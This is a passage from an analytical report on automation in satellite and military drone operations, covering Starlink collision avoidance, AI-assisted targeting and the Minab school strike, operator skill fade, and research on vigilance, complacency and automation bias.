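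Better documented figures come from companies. *Impact of Launch Cadence on the Automation & Economics of Constellation Operations* (Pizzuto and Ziegler, 2024) collects published accounts of commercial fleets. Planet, which sells images of the Earth, reduced the number of operators per satellite in its SkySat fleet from eight in 2013 to 0.8 in 2018. Manual work across the fleet fell from 16 person-hours a day to three. Planet replaced constant watching with alerts that call someone when a reading looks wrong. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, cut routine planning and orbit analysis work by 90% over several years and moved its staff from round-the-clock shifts to office hours.

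Pizzuto and Ziegler estimate that staffing one post day and night takes about 5.4 full-time employees. At that rate, if Lincoln was counting people on duty at once, his change would cut the total staff from about 92 to 16. This large saving would also leave far fewer people who know the satellites well.

Crews also shrink as a fleet ages. Pizzuto and Ziegler projected that a planned fleet of 330 navigation satellites, if launched rapidly, would need about 284 operators in its first year and 26 in its tenth. They fitted straight lines to a few data points, and the data for one of their three source fleets came from plans instead of results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the general pattern is plausible. A fleet has the most operators while it is new and they are still writing its automation. Later, a small crew inherits that automation, along with satellites that are starting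 to wear out.

Like the factory operators Bainbridge described, an operator who responds to alerts arrives without knowing what has been happening. A ten-minute contact with the satellite makes this worse, because an operator who spends eight minutes understanding the fault has two left to send commands.

No one seems to know how far the crews can shrink. At the event Defense One covered, Seth Whitworth, a Space Force official, asked how much the service would have to trust its tools before one person could review 10, 20 or 1,000 objects. "I don't know what that number is," he said. The Space Development Agency, which is building large military satellite fleets in low orbit, is still moving toward autonomy. Derek Tournear, then its director, told the conference where Lincoln spoke that the agency had made autonomous operation a key feature of the satellites it plans to start launching in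 2030.

*Human Factors for Space Operators* (Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues, 2025), published by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, makes the fullest argument that satellite crews need the same protection as air traffic controllers. Both jobs depend on technology and run day and night, with quiet stretches and sudden bursts of work. In aviation research, performance on a single task declines over time, and dull or partly automated tasks cause more mental fatigue than demanding ones. Alertness also dips between roughly three and five in the morning and again in the afternoon. The paper adds that complacency becomes a new risk as satellite operators move from doing the work to monitoring it.

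Stilwell and colleagues want satellite companies to manage fatigue as an organisation instead of leaving it to each worker, and to collect reports of small errors before a collision happens. They argue by analogy and give no measurements of satellite crews. The analogy is strongest for fatigue, because night shifts affect people in much the same way whatever they are watching. It is weaker for time pressure, because an air traffic controller may have a minute to separate two aircraft, while a satellite crew may know about a close approach days ahead. Their remark that satellites don't have accidents in orbit because "people fail on the ground" is overstated, since hardware also fails in orbit.

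Evidence on skill fade is thinner for satellite crews than for pilots. The staffing figures show that crews have less manual work, and the investigations show what a few crews didn't know. Neither measures how well an operator recovers a satellite after a year without practice. It is reasonable to expect some loss of skill, because recovery from safe mode is rare and complicated, but the size of that loss is unknown.

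### Avoiding a collision

Collision avoidance is the clearest case of satellites taking over a decision from their crews. It usually runs through five steps:

1. Operators share their satellites' predicted paths and the uncertainty in them. A US military unit, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, compares the paths with those of other tracked objects every eight hours.
2. If two objects will pass close together, the squadron issues a warning with the time, the predicted distance and the uncertainty.
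3. Software turns these figures into a probability of collision.
4. The operator, or software on the satellite, compares the probability with a threshold.
5. If the probability is higher, the satellite fires its thrusters to change its path slightly.

When the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, a simple formula gives the probability:

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

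R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted distance between them at their closest, and σ is the typical error in that prediction. Suppose R is 5 metres, σ is 100 metres and d is 200 metres. The first part is 25/20,000, or 0.00125, and the second is about 0.135, so P is about 0.00017, or 1 in 5,900. This is above the industry's usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the satellite should move.

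Now suppose that tracking is much worse and σ is 1,000 metres. The probability falls to about 1 in 82,000, below the threshold, although the satellites are no safer than before. It falls because the calculation spreads the possible positions over a larger area, so a smaller share of them would result in a collision. An operator would be wrong to find the low figure reassuring, because it may only reflect uncertainty about where the other object is. The right response might be to ask for better tracking.

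A lower threshold gives some protection against this. SpaceX (2026) reported in its latest half-yearly filing with the US Federal Communications Commission that its Starlink internet satellites move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. That is about 330 times stricter than the industry threshold, and a Starlink satellite would move in both examples. With the smaller error of 100 metres, the usual threshold would require a manoeuvre at predicted distances of up to about 225 metres, while Starlink's would require one at up to about 408 metres. Starlink also uses rules based on distance, which the example leaves out.

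Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. They made 148,696 in the previous half-year, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) reported 144,404 in the half-year to May 2025, up from 50,666 in the six months before. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* pointed out that SpaceX had lowered its threshold for manoeuvring during that near-tripling. A lower threshold produces more manoeuvres from the same traffic, so these figures don't show that the danger rose as quickly.

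In a conventional operation, a person can intervene before the thrusters fire. An analyst reads the warning, asks for more tracking or contacts the other operator, then approves the manoeuvre and sends the command when the satellite is next in range. Starlink's avoidance system runs on board the satellite, so people make their important decisions mostly beforehand, when they set the threshold for manoeuvring and agree with other operators who will move.

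When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually gives that operator responsibility for avoiding a collision early on, then takes responsibility near the time of closest approach, when its own satellite can still move if the other hasn't moved far enough. The two companies don't have to consult each time, but each crew has to know which of them is responsible at a given moment.

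SpaceX could employ enough people to approve every manoeuvre. At five minutes each, the 1,138 manoeuvres on an average day would take about 95 hours of work, which would require four people on duty around the clock, or about 22 employees. But the manoeuvres are small, and nearly all of them avoid collisions that wouldn't have happened, so the staff would soon approve them out of habit. A needless manoeuvre uses a little fuel and service time, so it makes sense to let the satellites act alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to strikes, because a needless strike can kill someone.

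Operators are more useful in exceptional cases. SpaceX listed 22 cases in the half-year in which a manoeuvre didn't reduce the risk to the target level. Twelve involved inconsistent radar tracking of the other object, and five involved newly launched satellites that the tracking system had not yet properly screened. In two, another satellite that could manoeuvre had an inaccurate published path or none at all. The remaining three followed an outage at the website that distributes warnings. This is SpaceX's own account, in which it blames almost all the trouble on other people's data, but it fits Cummings's condition that automation is safest when its sensors are reliable. The software can't move a satellite away from an object whose position it doesn't have. A person can telephone the object's owner if the owner has supplied a current number, though SpaceX complained that many operators don't.

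### From a picture to a target

The crew who keep an imaging satellite working usually have no part in deciding what happens to its pictures. An intelligence organisation asks for an image of a place, and planners fit the request into the satellite's schedule. The satellite sends down the picture with the time and location attached, and the picture can stay in use for years.

Software then looks for objects or for changes since an earlier picture. The Space Force has a pilot programme in which companies are developing software to interpret commercial satellite images. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Space Force commander said his staff used AI products "indirectly" in operations. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme.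 Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84%. The software may well have improved since. The percentages also combine mistakes as different as missing a tank, which may lose an army an opportunity, and labelling a school as a barracks, which may get children killed.

Recognition software matters most for targets that are new or moving. Militaries usually select fixed buildings through a slower process, which Albergotti (2026) described in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military leaders. Analysts study satellite images and other intelligence, then add a site to a list that may be decades old. For Iran, US Central Command keeps the list, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers check the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a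 strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel.

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines this information. Users plan strikes by clicking and dragging on a screen, and work that once took hours or days now takes minutes. The system can suggest targets, help rank them and work out the fuel and weapons needed. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

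*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was about one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers weren't necessarily limited to 86 seconds per target, because they could have checked many in advance. If each check took an hour, 42 people working around the clock could review 1,000 targets in a day. Commanders can therefore speed up targeting without rushing reviews if they also add reviewers. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up.

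### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Klare puts the toll at more than 170, most of them pupils. American officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

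The school was next to, or inside, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a visible outdoor play area by 2017. These changes had been visible for about a decade, but someone working from an older image could still have taken the whole site for a military base.

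Press accounts of the cause rely heavily on unnamed sources. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, saying officials had missed the changes in the images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. Even Iranian business listings included the school. Military experts told him the building would have been removed from the target list if the list had identified it as a school. They didn't know whether anyone had asked for the software comparison.

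Later reports gave a worse account of the review. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the platform used to prepare targets had repeatedly flagged the intelligence as out of date and in need of rechecking. The sources said senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", which directly contributed to the strike. If the sources are right, the officials went ahead despite a correct warning, which is not automation bias.

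Other reports blame reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Press reports citing American officials, which O'Connor summarised in November, list over-reliance on AI alongside old intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir denies that its product caused the strike and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a person made the final decision.

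These accounts can all be partly true. If an old database listed the site as military, Maven could have recommended it while working as Palantir intended. Reviewers might then have trusted the recommendation and dismissed the warning attached to it. A person would have made the final decision, as Amodei and Petraeus say, but without knowing that the building was a school. The software's design matters even if it did not malfunction, because its designers could either require someone to check old intelligence before a target goes forward or let users dismiss the warning and continue.

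A reviewer would not have needed to understand how Maven worked to stop this strike. The useful questions were when the newest picture was taken, whether anyone had compared it with an older one, and what stood on the site now. These are simple, but a reviewer with a long list of targets needs time to ask them and the authority to delay a strike until someone answers.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November 2026. Until it does, no one outside the Pentagon can establish who saw the warnings, how long the reviewers had for this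 target, or whether they had the authority to remove it from the list.

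## How operators' skills fade or never form

A reviewer with the time and authority to stop a strike still needs the skill to see when something is wrong with it. Operators may lack a skill because it has faded, because they never learned it (the machine was already doing the task when they started the job), or because the instructors who could have taught it have left.

These problems need different remedies. People usually relearn a faded skill much faster than they first learned it, so a short refresher may be enough. A newcomer needs a full course, and an organisation without instructors has to work out that course again first. A single test can't show which problem an operator has, because a pilot who botches a landing by hand may have forgotten how to do it or may never have known. To measure how much a skill has faded, researchers need a score from just after training, which is hard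 to get for people who trained years ago.

### The shape of forgetting

People tend to forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists often describe this with a power function, which Meixensperger and Bäuml, in *Items that are Subject to Retrieval-induced Forgetting show Slowed Forgetting over Time*, write as:

r(t) = a(1 + t)^(−b)

Here t is the time since learning, r(t) is the share the person still remembers, a is the share they remembered at the start, and b sets how fast they forget. Suppose a satellite operator gets 90% of the steps in a recovery procedure right just after training, b is 0.3 and t is in months. The operator would get 73% right after one month, 59% after three, 50% after six and 42% after a year. The score would fall by 17 percentage points in the first month and by about eight in the last six months. If b were 0.1, the operator would still get about 70%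 right after a year.

These numbers are invented, and the curve comes from studies of simpler kinds of memory. The experiments in *On the Form of Forgetting* measured how well people recalled words and recognized faces, and how well pigeons did on a matching task. In all three, the power function fitted the results better than five alternatives, including a straight line. Recovering a satellite is much more complicated than recalling a word, so the general shape of the curve is a better guide than any particular value of b.

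*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) uses 1,344 measurements from 457 reports to estimate how quickly people lose practical skills without practice. People lost half of their training gains in about six and a half months when measured by accuracy, and in about 13 months when measured by speed. The estimates assume a steady monthly loss, so they may miss a steeper drop at the start. All the skills involved movement, so the figures are more relevant to handling a joystick than to judging a target.

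### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the older review that researchers still use as a benchmark, covers mental as well as physical skills. It combines 178 results from studies, mostly done in laboratories, that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. It reports losses in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally differ.

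After more than a year without practice, the average loss was about 1.3 standard deviations, based on only three results. (The article's summary gives 1.4, which doesn't match its detailed results.) If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 90% of people had done just after training. A sentence in the article could be misread to mean that people kept 90% of their skill.

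The loss did not grow steadily with time. It averaged about 1.0 after gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.0 after six months to a year. A likely explanation is that studies with different gaps used different tasks, since people are unlikely to regain a skill by going longer without practice.

Two later reviews, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* and Tatel's (2023) *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, help to check which kinds of task people lose skill at fastest. Tatel's dissertation and the 2025 article draw on almost the same studies, so they count as one body of evidence.

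| Comparison | Average loss in Arthur and colleagues | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or mental tasks | 0.75 for physical, 1.15 for mental | *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* also links mental demands to greater loss |
| Speed or accuracy | 0.32 for speed, 1.00 for accuracy | *Procedural skill retention and decay* agrees, but with a much smaller difference |
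| Fixed sequences (such as a checklist) or continuous tasks (such as tracking) | 0.71 for fixed sequences, 1.04 for continuous tasks | *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports the opposite; Tatel found no consistent difference |

The evidence that mental skills fade faster than physical ones is fairly good. The evidence on checklists is weaker, because most of the continuous tasks in the 1998 review were also mental tasks, which may be why they faded faster. Tatel sees some signs that people lose simple and artificial tasks sooner, but considers the question of which practical skills fade fastest largely unresolved.

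A crew test that measures only speed can miss a loss of skill, because an operator who is out of practice may work through a procedure almost as quickly as before while making more mistakes.

Tests can also hide skill fade by giving people a chance to relearn. If an examiner averages ten attempts, nine better ones may mask a poor first attempt. Tatel found that people did better after the gap than before it in 378 of 1,352 measurements, and in 122 of those the gap was longer than a week. Practice during the gap or the test probably explains some of these results. In a real emergency, the operator's first attempt may be the only one, so the published averages may overstate how well operators would perform.

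### Airline pilots without their automation

Working pilots show a similar difference between physical and mental skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator for about five hours. A second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice. They flew some stretches on autopilot, some by hand with a display that showed which way to steer, and some by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two said they ever practised flying on basic instruments alone.

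Their hand-flying had held up fairly well. During arrival and the landing approach, turning off automation made no statistically significant difference to how often they strayed from their assigned course, height or speed. With so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. During arrival, for example, the pilots missed four of 48 assigned speeds on autopilot and 11 of 48 by hand with the steering display. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a busy phase in which they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

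The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but only one got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were at least two nautical miles from the point for abandoning the landing when they thought they had reached it. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum height for the approach. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were or what came next.

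The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and made some of the instruments give false readings. Almost every pilot noticed a problem, but many had trouble deciding what to do. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

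Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airlines' refresher courses did no better than the rest, perhaps because the courses covered only a few familiar faults.

All 16 pilots had practised hand-flying thoroughly in their early training, and Casner and colleagues warn that the good result for this skill may not hold if airlines train pilots differently. The result is therefore weak evidence about a Reaper pilot who has only ever used automatic landing.

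An experiment on flight planning shows more clearly what happens when a program takes over a newly learned task. Researchers taught 59 students to work out headings, times and fuel with a circular slide rule, training each one until they got every answer right in a practice test. Of these students, 46 completed five further sessions, held two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three between, 18 students kept using it, 16 used a program that did the calculations and 12 alternated between the two.

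| Method in the middle sessions | Correct in first session | Correct in last session | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Alternating | 83% | 47% | 36 |
| Program | 77% | 37% | 40 |

The fall was significantly larger with the program than with the slide rule. Students who had used the program also found the last session harder work than the first, while the other two groups did not. The students using the program had planned flights every two weeks but had not practised the skills they would need without it.

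The students had only just learned the task and got no feedback on their answers, which may be why even the slide rule group got worse. The groups also started at different levels, so the gap between the slide rule and program groups in the last session was only 13 points. Because no group stayed away for eight weeks, the experiment can't show whether using the program was better than not planning flights.

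### Skills that never form

Operators can also spend years in a job without learning an important part of it. *Training Aviation Manned-Unmanned Teaming Skills at Home Station* (Stewart, Bruce and Dean, 2013) describes this problem among US Army drone operators who were supposed to scout alongside attack helicopters. Earlier research by the Army Research Institute had found that these operators were seldom proficient in reconnaissance and had few chances to practise it at their home bases. Researchers identified 20 important mission skills that most newly trained operators performed badly or not at all.

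The institute's researchers interviewed officers, platoon leaders and trainers in three brigades. Rules on flying drones in civilian airspace limited practice at home, as did a shortage of suitable ranges, so operators learned reconnaissance on the job while deployed. In the United States, their units' only real opportunity to practise was at large combat training centres. But one centre the researchers visited assessed crews of the Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, on measures such as hours flown and successful launches and recoveries, rather than on their reconnaissance.

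The findings show how flying hours can overstate competence, but they are too old to describe today's operators, and automation did not cause this gap. A crew can spend hundreds of hours with a drone that follows its own route without getting better at working out what the people below are doing. A currency rule based only on hours would let that crew keep flying.

The skills could be taught. Stewart and colleagues had 62 newly trained operators practise one of two kinds of report on a laptop, either a sighting of possible enemies or an assessment of damage after an attack. Operators whose worked examples gave them less and less help learned better than those who studied completed examples at their own pace. The researchers retested them after 48 hours, too soon to show how well they would remember the skill months later.

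Studies of professionals who use AI suggest that skill loss and missed learning can both happen quickly. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, that rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI.

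These doctors work much like a drone's sensor operator, who may also search live video for small objects with the help of software that marks them. But the study compared two periods rather than assigning patients at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years, so the doctors may have started searching less carefully rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma.

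Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment is better evidence on learning because they assigned people at random. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers an unfamiliar software library to learn. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, while those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, and finding faults is a large part of a satellite crew's work after an unexpected safe mode. But the programmers had only a short task and took the test soon afterwards, whereas a satellite crew has months to learn a system. Neither study can show how large the effect would be for drone or satellite crews.

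An organisation can lose its instructors much more slowly. Suppose an air force has 40 people who can teach crews to land a drone by hand, and it stops training new ones. If 15% of the remaining instructors leave each year, about 18 will be left after five years and eight after ten. The air force may not notice the loss until it needs them, because few crews will ask for the course.

Satellite operators face a similar risk when a small crew inherits automation written by a larger one. The new crew may know which commands to send without knowing why their predecessors chose them. Written procedures help but can't cover every fault, so someone still has to teach newcomers how to reason about the rest. The Army operators who learned reconnaissance on deployment relied on informal teaching of this kind. That teaching stops when deployments end unless experienced crews pass on what they learned.

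### Moral judgement as a practised skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people can lose moral skills much as workers lose manual skills when a machine takes over their craft. She built on Aristotle's view that people learn to judge well by repeatedly making judgements in real situations. Knowing the rules is not enough, because a person also has to notice what matters in a particular situation and be able to act on it under pressure. If machines take over the situations where people practise this, fewer people will become good at it. Vallor applied the argument to war, among other fields, and accepted that some uses of technology could strengthen moral skills instead.

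A Reaper crew that watches a compound for hours gets this kind of practice. The crew may see children coming and going, argue about whether to wait, and later see what the strike did. A planner who marks out an area for a drone to search gets much less practice, especially if the drone sends back no video.

Research on skill retention suggests that mental skills need regular practice, which makes Vallor's argument plausible. But Casner and colleagues tested navigation and fault-finding, not moral judgement, which may last even when those skills fade. Moral judgement is also harder to score, since people disagree about the right answer. Researchers could more easily measure parts of it, such as whether an operator notices a child near a target and says so. More experience does not always improve judgement either, since a crew that carries out many strikes may become more careful or may just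 get used to them.

Operators can practise moral judgement outside the job. Before soldiers meet an enemy, armies have long had to teach them when to hold their fire, through exercises, past cases and the law of war, because no one wants them to learn by making fatal mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt that automation must erode moral judgement, but someone has to arrange the practice that the job no longer provides.

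Practice also has to resemble the job. Arthur and colleagues found that skills declined by an average of about 2.1 standard deviations when people were later tested under different conditions from their training, and by 0.9 when the conditions were similar. Only four results came from different conditions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, an unhurried classroom discussion may be poor preparation for refusing a target with 15 seconds left to decide.

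Automation may also free attention for moral judgement. A crew that doesn't have to steer can spend longer looking at the people near a target, if they use the time that way. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Commanders may also use the time saved to give each crew more drones. This argument is therefore strongest for a crew with one target to watch and enough time to discuss it.

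### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills become obsolete, and practising them takes time away from more useful ones. Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on what the operator has to do when the machine fails or is wrong. If only a person can fix the problem, and there will be time to do so, at least some operators need the skill to fix it. They may also need skills that help them notice the problem.

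Keeping a Reaper steady by hand over a satellite link fails this test because of the delay, so a reliable backup on the aircraft is a better safeguard. Recovering a satellite from safe mode passes, because the crew should have time to work out what went wrong. Reading an image without recognition software also passes. An operator who can't recognise a school in a satellite picture has no independent way to tell that the software has mislabelled it.

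Casner and colleagues' experiment with pilots shows why it helps to break a task into parts. Tuning a radio beacon matters much less in a cockpit with a working flight computer, but with any navigation equipment, a pilot has to keep track of the aircraft's position and the next step.

Learning an obsolete method can also be useful. The flight-planning researchers interviewed six pilots, who preferred to leave exact calculations to a computer but thought beginners should first learn to calculate by hand, because it helped them estimate an answer and notice when the computer's answer "does not look right". The researchers did not test this opinion. If it is correct, working out a few collision probabilities by hand could help a satellite operator notice when a low figure only reflects poor tracking.

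Landing a Reaper by hand is a harder case, because someone has to do it if the landing software can't. A few specialised crews could be enough if the drone has the fuel to reach an airfield where one of them is on duty. There would also have to be enough of these crews to keep practising and to train their replacements.

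## How monitoring weakens attention and judgement

Practice maintains a skill, but an operator also has to notice when to use it. A sensor operator who can tell a school from a barracks won't do so if she has stopped looking closely at the screen or accepts the label that software has put on the building. Even skilled operators can fail as monitors because their vigilance declines, boredom leaves them unready for a sudden emergency, they stop checking a machine that usually works, or they follow its advice when it is wrong.

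### Declining vigilance

Vigilance is readiness to notice small changes that come at unpredictable times. During the Second World War, radar operators in British aircraft were missing submarines, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out how long a person could usefully keep watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, and respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more in later half-hours.

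An operator whose vigilance is declining catches a signal early in the watch but misses an equally clear one later, whereas someone who lacked the skill would probably miss both.

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, looked for a similar decline among people supervising drones. Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours as the vehicles searched a map for targets. Software planned what the vehicles did and prompted each person to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers filmed everyone and recorded what they were paying attention to. Attention to the display fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. On average, people gave the display their full attention for 34% of the session, watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for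 22%, and ignored it for 44%.

Researchers disagree about why attention declines during monitoring. Some think that people with little to do become less alert, while others think that watching is hard work and wears people out. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues cite research on both sides in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Porat and colleagues report that experienced drone operators who checked 65 readings across five drones against a paper checklist found the work exhausting in less than an hour. This shows that monitoring can be tiring, but these operators were much busier than someone watching an empty road.

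### Boredom and sudden overload

A Predator pilot quoted by Mkrtchyan and colleagues said 90% of the job was boring, and described watching a house for 12 hours while "trying to stay awake until someone walks out". *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a research review, links such boredom to automation that removes people from direct physical contact with the system they run.

In the four-hour experiment, required tasks took up less than 2% of participants' time. Participants had phones, books and the internet, but they also did extra work that the task didn't require, and spent about 11% of the session using the controls. Those who did more extra work tended to find and destroy targets faster. However, the software became worse at tracking targets already found, because participants kept interrupting its plans. Boredom may therefore lead operators to interfere with automation that is working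 well, as well as to look away.

Boredom doesn't affect everyone equally. When Mkrtchyan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with nine students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the students were distracted only 12% of the time. Most scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored, and they were also paid more. The researchers wanted to test whether chimes would bring wandering attention back to the screen, but most participants weren't distracted enough for the chimes to help.

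Distraction also did less harm than one might expect. According to Cummings and colleagues, four of the five best performers in the earlier experiment were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best scored only 1% below the best by switching regularly between the display and other things. (Their summary says this person was distracted for almost a third of the session, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues say about 45%.) But only four targets appeared in four hours, so a minute's inattention usually made little difference. It could matter much more when a crew is about to fire, because a child could walk into the target area in that time.

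The crew may have to shoot during the remaining 10% of the Predator pilot's time. Within a few minutes, they have to work out what has changed, talk to a commander, check for civilians and aim. Cummings thinks dull work makes it hard for operators to act quickly when they are suddenly needed, MIT News reported. Overloaded operators deal with one urgent task and drop others, or decide before looking at all the evidence.

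The four-hour experiment provides some evidence of this. People who destroyed hostile targets quickly tended to be slower and less accurate when the command centre told them to search somewhere else. People with more required work also answered messages more slowly, although even they were far from busy. These are correlations among 30 people, so differences in ability or strategy may explain them. Chen and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they did not use all the information they had. None of these results shows how much worse a crew handles an emergency after a dull shift than after a busy one.

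### Complacency

Checking a machine takes time that the operator could spend on something else, and each success makes the next check seem less necessary. *The Development of Overtrust* illustrates this with an imaginary robot that feeds a cat while the cat's owner is on holiday. The owner would have to miss a jungle trip to call and check that the cat has been fed, and after several successful feedings, the trip seems like the better choice.

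An operator who has watched a drone land itself safely 500 times has good reason to check it less often than on its first flight. Operators show complacency when they check less often than they should, given the machine's reliability and the consequences of a failure. Researchers can measure how often operators check by tracking their eye movements or recording which screens they open.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. People in a simple flight simulator steered by hand and managed the fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to correct any faults the automation missed. They caught about 33% of these when the automation's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

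Participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, so the others' failures weren't due to an inability to read a gauge. The others had stopped checking often enough because they had other work and the automation seemed predictable. This is a bad sign for drone crews, who usually have several other jobs. However, the participants weren't professional pilots, and a gauge is much simpler to monitor than a video of a street.

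The students in the chime experiment may have shown an early stage of complacency. They paid less attention to the display in their second session than in their first, and several said they now knew the system and felt they could meet their goals with less monitoring. They may have been right, since learning how much attention a task needs is part of becoming good at it. An operator can't easily tell this kind of learning from complacency until something goes wrong.

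### Automation bias

People often use a machine's answer instead of looking at the evidence themselves, and this is the main cause of automation bias. Operators show this bias when they follow the machine's advice even though they had, or could easily have looked at, evidence against it. A good experiment therefore has to give people a way to discover that the advice is wrong.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated system, using a program that diagnosed its faults. The program helped them most of the time, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of the participants followed it.

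Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice about simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

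The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, whether or not they were right. Participants never found out during the task whether an answer was correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike.

| | Students in a laboratory | American adults online |
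|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Average age | 21 | 42 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's disagreement raised the share of people who changed their answer by 57 percentage points among the students and 65 among the online adults. The loss of accuracy applies only to the half of rounds when it disagreed, so over the whole task the loss was roughly nine points for the students and 12 for the online adults.

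The robot's appearance mattered little. Students trusted it about equally whether it stood beside them or appeared on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking, humanlike robot and in 65.1% of those with a plain machine that gave its advice in a text box. People who thought the robot intelligent or had been unsure of their first answer were more likely to give way, and these opinions mattered more than the robot's appearance.

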